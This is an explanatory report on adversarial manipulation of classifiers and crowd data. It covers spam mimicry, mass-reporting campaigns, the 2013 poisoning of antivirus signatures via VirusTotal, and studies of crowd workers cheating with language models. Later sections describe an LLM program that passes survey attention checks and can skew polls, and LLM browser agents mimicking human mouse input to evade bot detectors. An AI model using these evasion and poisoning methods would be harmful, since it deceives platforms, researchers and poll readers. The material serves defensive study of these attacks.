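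Google also tried to limit what spammers could learn from Gmail. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder by how suspicious each message was, which would have helped users find good mail there. They also saw that spam scores in the message headers would benefit people who read Gmail in other programs. But both features would have helped spammers who send test messages to their own accounts. EvadeML, the program that bred disguised PDFs, relied on exact scores of this sort.

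### Disguises in real mail and malware

Bursztein also describes a case of imitation, in which a spammer noticed that if an email contained the same multipart attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added a first part listing many reputable domains, which readers would not see, hoping the filter would count them in the message's favour. Readers saw only the advertisement. Skylight Cyber used text from a game in the same way against Cylance. Bursztein does not say how many of the spammer's messages got through.

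Criminals can also buy this kind of help from underground services. Some test a file against all the common antivirus programs, and others disguise malicious documents and guarantee that antivirus programs will not detect them. These services are good evidence that attackers adapt to classifiers in practice, but they are better evidence of evasion in general than of mimicry, because the disguised documents need not resemble benign files.

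### Reports meant to silence people

False reports can also remove legitimate material. Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated abuse of its reporting systems to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. How such an attack relates to classifiers depends on what the platform does with a report:

- If reports become training labels, false ones poison the classifier.
- If the number of reports is one of the classifier's features, false reports change its decision about one account but not the rule it has learned.
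- If reports only place a post in a queue, human reviewers decide, and the attacker has to mislead them.

In December 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the removal of a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other government critics. Its members sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints about a target. They mostly used authentic accounts and duplicates of them, so a check for fake accounts would have missed many of the accounts filing complaints. According to a passage from Meta's full report, reproduced in a catalogue hosted by Hack Liberty, many members also ran fake accounts that posed as their targets, then reported the real accounts as impostors.

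That trick gives a reviewer or classifier apparent evidence for the complaint, because two accounts with the same name do exist. Meta's automated systems had detected and disabled some of the fakes. But Gleicher did not state in the announcement how many real accounts Facebook wrongly removed, or whether software or people judged the complaints.

Pearson's Reuters report, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*, also describes a separate group in Vietnam called E47, which had called on its members to report posts they disliked. Facebook had removed the group in July.

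Meta found a similar operation in Bolivia and linked it to the government and the ruling party, Movimiento al Socialismo. According to JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023), the operation combined fake accounts with mass reporting to suppress opposition figures. Here too, the intent is much better documented than the effect on any classifier.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement had the model edit reports on covert operations against critics of the Chinese government. The user claimed that operators had tried to trigger X's automated moderation against a critic named Hui Bo by posting abuse under his tweets, provoking him into arguing, then reporting his replies thousands of times. The user also claimed that X had restricted Hui Bo's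 account as a result.

OpenAI confirmed that the account was restricted on 29 November 2025, but could not establish whether anyone had sent the reports. The user may have exaggerated the operation's success, but also admitted that platforms had quickly removed almost 200 of its accounts in another campaign. If the operators did send the reports, some of Hui's angry replies may still have broken X's rules. In that case, the attack would resemble clean-label poisoning, because the reports would have been accurate and checking them for errors would not have stopped it.

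For cases like these, Bursztein advises operators always to assess whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other evidence before penalising anyone. He also warns against punishing whoever seems to benefit from an abuse, because attackers sometimes buy fake likes for an innocent person's photo to cover their tracks or get that person penalised.

### Clean files that looked infected

Antivirus companies receive too many files to examine by hand, so they exchange samples and verdicts. Many of these pass through VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with multiple antivirus products and shares the results with security companies. A company's automated system may then classify a file and generate a signature, a pattern that its product uses to recognise the file and similar ones. An attacker can exploit this process to make the system learn to flag harmless software.

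Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, describe an attack on Microsoft, where they worked. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus product began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers before Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Microsoft found that someone had sent its systems hundreds of specially crafted files the day before.

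In their conference slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, explain the method:

1. The attacker took clean programs and inserted fragments of malware signatures into the section that stores resources such as icons and text. The attacker uploaded about 300 of these files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a sender's location.
2. Several antivirus products recognised the fragments and flagged the files. Their makers passed the files on to other companies.
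3. Microsoft's system took the files for disguised malware and generated a signature. The signature matched clean code that the altered file shared with the original program.
4. Microsoft's product then flagged the original program on customers' computers. A partner company that had copied the signature made the same mistake.

This is mimicry in reverse, because the attacker gave harmless files the measured properties of malware. It is also poisoning, because the altered files changed the rule that Microsoft applied to other files. The system derived a signature from labelled examples instead of fitting a statistical model, so it matches a broad definition of a classifier better than a narrow one.

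From late April, Microsoft received about 2,000 junk files designed to exploit another weakness, the reliance of some of its signatures on checksums. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and an attacker can construct a different file with the same one. One junk file led to a signature that also matched a clean game emulator, which Microsoft classed as a near miss. Two other crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that compares antivirus products. Such tests can reward companies for flagging harmless junk and so encourage them to copy one another's mistakes.

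Microsoft changed its system to look for crafted clean files and use only narrower signatures for them. It also began requiring a match to use a longer fingerprint that is much harder to forge. Microsoft started watching for anomalies in the data from users' computers and proposed that companies state where each shared sample came from. Batchelder and Jia do not report testing these measures against a new attack.

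Kaspersky had a similar problem in November 2012, according to *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, by the company's founder (Kaspersky, 2015). Its products wrongly flagged the Steam games program, a game centre from Mail.ru and the Chinese chat program QQ. Over several months, the company had received several dozen copies of these programs with malicious code added. The false positives began only when the programs' owners released updates, which closely resembled the altered copies in Kaspersky's malware database. The company upgraded its detection algorithms, but the altered files kept arriving in 2013.

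Other companies also received altered files. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves a year over four years, ending in early 2013 after the company set up special filters. Several operators independently reported the same kind of attack, so there is little doubt that it took place.

### The allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015, Reuters reported that Kaspersky's company had itself carried out such attacks. The story, which iTnews reprinted as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, relied on two anonymous former employees. They said that researchers at the company had studied rivals' products for weeks or months to find ways to make them flag good files. The campaign allegedly targeted Microsoft, AVG and Avast, among others, and lasted more than ten years, peaking between 2009 and 2013. The former employees also said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the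 attacks, partly because he thought smaller companies were copying his work.

The company strongly denied the allegation. Kaspersky called it a mixture of facts and fiction, published without evidence, and pointed out that his own products had suffered from the attacks.

Kaspersky had publicly complained about other companies copying its verdicts. In 2010, it presented an experiment with ten harmless files that VirusTotal listed as ones Kaspersky considered malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies flagged them. An operator who counted these verdicts as separate votes would have had up to 15 votes against a file, all based on Kaspersky's verdict. Label aggregation fails in the same way when workers copy one another.

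A competitor had run a similar test. Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and half did a week later. Sharov said that Dr.Web never labelled the files malicious. He doubted the Reuters allegation and questioned its timing, during a period of tension between Russia and the United States.

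The 2010 experiment gives Kaspersky a plausible motive and shows that it knew about the weakness, but a public demonstration with harmless files is very different from secret sabotage. The technique that the former employees described matches what happened to Microsoft, but Batchelder and Jia had presented it at an industry conference two years before the story appeared, so people with no part in the attack could also have described it. The two sources declined to give details of any specific attack, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

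Nobody else has been able to name a culprit either. Participants at a 2013 industry meeting considered whether it was another antivirus company or a powerful attacker testing how to avoid detection. Avast's operations chief suspected skilled malware writers of tricking the industry for fun. Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he thought fixing the weakness was more important. There is therefore strong evidence that someone poisoned shared malware data, but only weak evidence that Kaspersky did it.

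### Mutated ransomware on VirusTotal

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the research organisation MITRE, includes another case from VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, credits it to McAfee's threat research team, which had found a set of files from one ransomware family, all with the same compile time. Someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants of one original. The variants were 74 to 98 percent similar, according to a copy of the original case text hosted by Hack Liberty. Several companies classified them as ransomware, although most would not run.

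According to the text, the files poisoned the machine learning models used to identify this ransomware, but it includes no measurements of any model before and after the upload, and no proof of why someone uploaded the files. An attacker may have uploaded them to fill training sets with useless examples, but someone simply trying out metame could have produced the same files.

It is also unclear how much harm the labels did. A broken copy of ransomware is not a legitimate program, so flagging it inconveniences almost nobody. The copies would do harm if a classifier learned the wrong features from them and then missed working ransomware, but the case text does not show that this happened. Inclusion in ATLAS doesn't establish it either, because MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the ATLAS case studies as a mix of real attacks and realistic exercises.

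### Tay, reCAPTCHA and app ratings

Writers on data poisoning often mention Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because users had deliberately got it to post racist and other offensive messages. Tay is a poor guide to what false labels do to a classifier, because it wrote messages instead of sorting inputs into categories. Some users had also told it to repeat their words, which a program can do without learning anything from them.

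An early version of reCAPTCHA showed visitors two scanned words. One had a known spelling and served as a gold question, and the other needed people to transcribe it. In 2009, users of the message board 4chan tried to type the same false answer for the unknown word while answering the known one correctly. They wanted to pass the test faster and cast more votes in an online poll run by *Time* magazine, and the false transcriptions were a side effect.

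Such an attack is difficult when several people must give the same answer. If a word needs three matching answers and 1 percent of visitors are attackers, all three will come from attackers for only one word in a million. The attack produced false transcriptions of printed words, which could have damaged a classifier only if someone later used them for training.

In 2017, 4chan users also left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its position in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein calls this one of the most egregious abuses of user feedback that Google saw that year, but he doesn't say how far the app fell. The target was a ranking, as in the Chatbot Arena simulations.

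### Why so few cases are public

Attacks that block legitimate material are much easier to notice than attacks that let harmful material through, so they may be overrepresented in the public record. When Microsoft's product blocked printer software, customers called to complain. If poisoning had instead made the product ignore one piece of malware, the result would have looked like an ordinary miss, and the victims might not have known about it.

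Operators can also look for an attack and fail to find one. After the 2013 incidents, Microsoft searched three months of data for signs that someone had used its antivirus product to attack other software. It found six suspicious events but could not reach a conclusion about any of them. False positives have many innocent causes, and companies often correct them after only a few customers have noticed.

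Operators who find an attack have reasons to say little about it, since a detailed account could help the next attacker and embarrass a company whose customers rely on its judgement. Bursztein's description of Gmail's defences, for example, mentions "a few other secret techniques". Meta publishes many of its removals, but these cover only the networks it caught. MITRE runs a scheme for reporting AI incidents, which may reveal more cases if operators are willing to use it.

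## Measurements of dishonest and automated crowd workers

The simulated attacks on pooled answers assumed that malicious workers made up between about 3 and 30 percent of the crowd. The researchers chose those shares, so they are no guide to how many attackers a real crowd contains. Measurements of real crowds exist, but they often mix four groups:

- Careless workers mean to do the task but misread it or lose attention.
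- Workers who cheat for pay skip the task to earn the fee sooner.
- Saboteurs want particular answers to come out wrong.
- Software posing as a person can work for a cheat or for a saboteur.

Random guessing and deliberate sabotage affect the labels very differently. Suppose 1,000 workers vote on one message, and 568 of them are honest and right 80 percent of the time, casting about 454 correct votes. If the other 432 guess at random, they add about 216 correct votes, and the right label wins with about 670. If they are saboteurs who all vote for the wrong label, the right label loses with about 454.

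### A survey of 1,000 workers in 2015

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2015), Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues paid 1,000 workers 20 cents each to answer 34 questions on CrowdFlower, a marketplace that passed tasks on to other platforms. They left some of CrowdFlower's quality controls off to see how workers ordinarily behave. Two questions checked attention, and 432 workers failed at least one. Gadiraju and colleagues called these workers untrustworthy, but noted that they were not necessarily malicious.

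Only 335 workers gave perfect answers. Five experts sorted the other 665 by behaviour, and put some of them in two classes:

| Class | Typical behaviour | Share of the 665 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast deceivers | Typed gibberish or pasted the same text everywhere | Over 70% together with rule breakers |
| Rule breakers | Ignored an instruction, such as giving fewer than five keywords | See above |
| Smart deceivers | Kept to the format but gave meaningless answers, such as "one, two, three" | About 13% |
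| "Gold standard preys" | Answered well but failed an attention check | Over 6% |
| Ineligible workers | Did not meet the stated conditions for taking part | About 2.5% |

Smart deceivers are the hardest to catch with gold questions. At least 47 of them passed both checks, about 8 percent of all workers who passed both.

None of these classes consists of saboteurs. Someone who types "one, two, three" wants the fee and doesn't care what the operator concludes, while a saboteur cares about particular answers and has good reason to do the rest of the work well. The survey asked workers about their recent tasks, so a saboteur had little to gain from targeting it. The 43 percent who failed a check therefore can't be used to estimate the share of attackers, and the figure comes from one marketplace more than ten years ago.

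### Carelessness and paid cheating since then

Recent figures vary just as widely. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural, and discarded 23 of 41 crowd workers for inattention or poor work. All 41 had to be paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. CloudResearch, which recruits survey respondents and builds fraud detection tools, reported that 18 to 32 percent of respondents on three platforms were problematic or fraudulent. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, researcher Justin Sulik puts junk data at 5 to 10 percent, depending on the platform. These sources define bad work and filter workers differently, so the figures cannot be averaged into one rate.

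The same article describes how researchers mistook dishonest workers for bots. In a 2022 paper, researchers concluded that less than 3 percent of their responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a large marketplace for small tasks, came from people. Between 2018 and 2023, Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues ran a series of studies that included MTurk accounts with a history of poor data. They showed the account holders pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, and 96 percent used the Indian names. Video interviews confirmed that suspected bots were people, many of whom spoke little English and were pretending to qualify for surveys. Litman also found Facebook posts offering MTurk accounts for sale.

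### Workers who ask a language model

Workers can now cheat by pasting questions into a chatbot. To look for this, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded their keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They recruited participants on MTurk and Prolific, another recruitment platform. The share who appeared to use a language model ranged from under 10 percent on Prolific to over 80 percent on MTurk. These figures include people who only had a model polish their own text, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm any individual case.

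A larger study gives a similar figure for Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 participants between May and July 2025 and found that about 9 percent submitted text they could not have typed. Other studies that Xu and Malkin review give estimates from about 21 to 46 percent. Some of these estimates are based on what participants admitted and others on the style of their answers.

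Researchers who hire crowds notice the problem less often than these rates suggest. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowds. Only 44 of the 100 had seen answers written by a language model, though the share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

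These studies all cover written answers. A worker who labels messages can read a chatbot's answer in another window and click "spam" by hand, which leaves no pasted text and no missing keystrokes. Workers may therefore use language models for labelling more often than the keystroke figures indicate, but the studies did not measure this.

Preventing workers from using language models also has drawbacks. Xu and Malkin found no such use among 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked to avoid AI. On MTurk, where they blocked copying and pasting, the quality of the answers fell.

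### A program that answers surveys by itself

Software can also replace the worker entirely. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that reads each survey page, passes the question to a language model and enters the answer. A prompt of about 500 words gives the model an age, income, education and home state, and the program includes the model's earlier answers so that new ones stay consistent with them. To look human, the program waits as long as a person would need to read the page, moves the mouse and types letter by letter, with mistakes and corrections.

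Westwood gave a language-model program 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. He also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution, and the program declined 97.7 percent of them. However, it named 75 percent of US state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

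The program can be used to manipulate a survey's results as well as to cheat. When Westwood instructed it to favour one party, it still reported its assigned party membership but changed its other answers. He calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have changed who led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Those polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. The result of a close poll is easier to change than a set of labels, because a poll has one total and no correct answers to check responses against.

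Westwood ran the program on his own surveys, and acknowledges that an attacker would also need accounts that a panel selects. The need for accounts is the central objection in Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, a program that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and a program that runs its own account on a recruitment platform. Westwood demonstrated only the second. Platforms such as Prolific track each account's history and devices, so a program that runs its own account would have to build a credible record and avoid their checks for artificial activity. Rothschild and colleagues add that Westwood has not released his code, so others cannot repeat his tests. One of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

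### Two estimates for 2026

Two preprints from 2026 tried to measure how many respondents are programs:

| | Agent study led by Prolific | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | 10 | 7 |
| Flagged on MTurk | 11–16% | 40% |
| Flagged on Prolific | at most 1% | 6% |
| People wrongly flagged in the validation test | 0 of 124 | 2.4% |

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which fits older scripts better than language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different types of platform were several times larger than the effect of automated programs or chatbot help. Prolific's chief executive, Bradley, cited the results in an open letter arguing that the alarm was greater than the evidence justified.

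According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders cannot examine. Westwood declined an invitation to take part. In a trial, the tool recognised all 125 surveys completed by five kinds of AI agent and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With no errors among only 124 people, the tool's actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent (at 95 percent confidence), so false alarms alone could account for every flag outside MTurk. The tool might also miss agents unlike the five kinds in the trial.

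*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used tests that separated three AI agents from people whose identities were verified in person. If 2.4 percent of people fail such tests and every agent does, a failure rate of 6 percent means that about 3.7 percent of respondents are agents. The real share may be lower, because people who answer carelessly online or consult a chatbot may fail more often than people tested in person. The two studies' results for Prolific differ severalfold, but both found by far the most suspicious accounts on MTurk, so an operator's choice of platform matters more than any general estimate.

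### What a browser records

An agent that enters a crowd this way carries out a mimicry attack on the platform's bot detector. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, tested how far imitation helps it. They used three sources of data:

- recordings of people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions
- 5,000 artificial examples of older bots, generated from assumed ranges of behaviour
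- 1,025 sessions in which the language model Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers by program

Detectors trained only to separate people from older bots did badly on agents. A simple neural network mistook 39.1 percent of the agents for people, though XGBoost, another type of classifier, mistook none. When Choudhary and colleagues added "agent" as a third category and trained on examples of it, their classifiers recognised every agent.

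They then tried every combination of up to five of their 17 measures of behaviour. Two measures were enough to identify every agent, for example the number of mouse movement events per second and the variation in how long the button stays down. A single measure also identified every agent, but only because the classifier labelled every session as an agent. The average F1 score over the three categories was 90.4 with the pair above and 99.1 with the best five measures, mainly because more measures help to separate people from older bots.

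The agents imitated people at five levels:

| Level | What the agent imitated | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1,025 |
| 2 | Curved mouse paths, human click lengths and random pauses | 150 |
| 3 | Paths from a neural network trained on human movements | 300 |
| 4 | The same, with a slight tremor and human timing | 300 |
| 5 | Recorded movements of real people, adjusted to fit the page | 524 |

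The detector recognised every session at every level. A browser records more than the cursor's path. When a person uses a mouse, the browser receives a stream of small movements before each click, and separate events when the wheel turns. Playwright sends the browser commands to click or scroll. At level 5, the path came from a real person, but the final click still arrived without the usual movements before it, and the page scrolled without wheel events. The attacker had copied the feature that people think of as human and left the others unchanged, as the PDF attackers did when they copied fonts and page counts.

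An attacker can avoid these traces by sending input through the operating system, which makes it look to the browser like input from a real mouse. Choudhary and colleagues did not test this but expect it would defeat their detector. They also used only one language model and one control tool. The human sessions came from a different project and task. The detector still worked when the researchers removed measures tied to the task, but that does not rule out differences in how the two projects recorded events. Nobody has tested the detector on Westwood's program, and it cannot detect a person who copies a chatbot's answers by hand.

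### Gold questions, identity checks and redundancy

Gold questions detect wrong answers, but language models often answer correctly. In the keystroke study on Prolific, participants who outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated labelling tasks from published research and found that language models agreed with the original human labellers about as well as the labellers agreed with one another. The study's 165 crowd workers agreed less with the original labellers. A worker who secretly uses a model may therefore score better on gold questions than an honest worker.

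The study also found that crowd workers disagreed more on texts that divided the language models. An attacker might therefore run several models on the items to guess where honest workers will disagree, then lie on those items and label the rest correctly. Unlike the simulated attackers, this attacker would not need to see the honest workers' answers. No experiment has yet tested this attack.

Identity checks make each extra account more expensive, but a bought or rented account belongs to a real person and may pass them. A good record doesn't guarantee honest work either. Every participant in Xu and Malkin's survey had an approval rate above 98 percent, including those on MTurk. Links between accounts may be more useful. In the keystroke study, participants who outsourced answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

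Redundancy protects labels only if workers make their mistakes independently. Suppose an operator collects five labels per message, each right 80 percent of the time, and one party controls some of the accounts. The table shows how often the majority is right if those accounts all repeat one model's answer, and if they all lie:

| Linked accounts among the five | All repeat a model that is right 80% of the time | All lie |
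|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 94% | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 51% |
| 3 or more | 80% | 0% |

Buying more labels from such a crowd adds little. If the errors of any two workers have a correlation of r, the average of n labels is only as reliable as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five labels are worth 1.7 independent labels, and fifty are worth just under 2. This can happen without any attacker, if many workers separately consult the same chatbot.

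An operator who can tell that accounts belong together can count them as one vote. With three lying accounts and two honest workers, this raises the accuracy of the majority vote from 0 to 64 percent, because the majority is right whenever both honest workers are.
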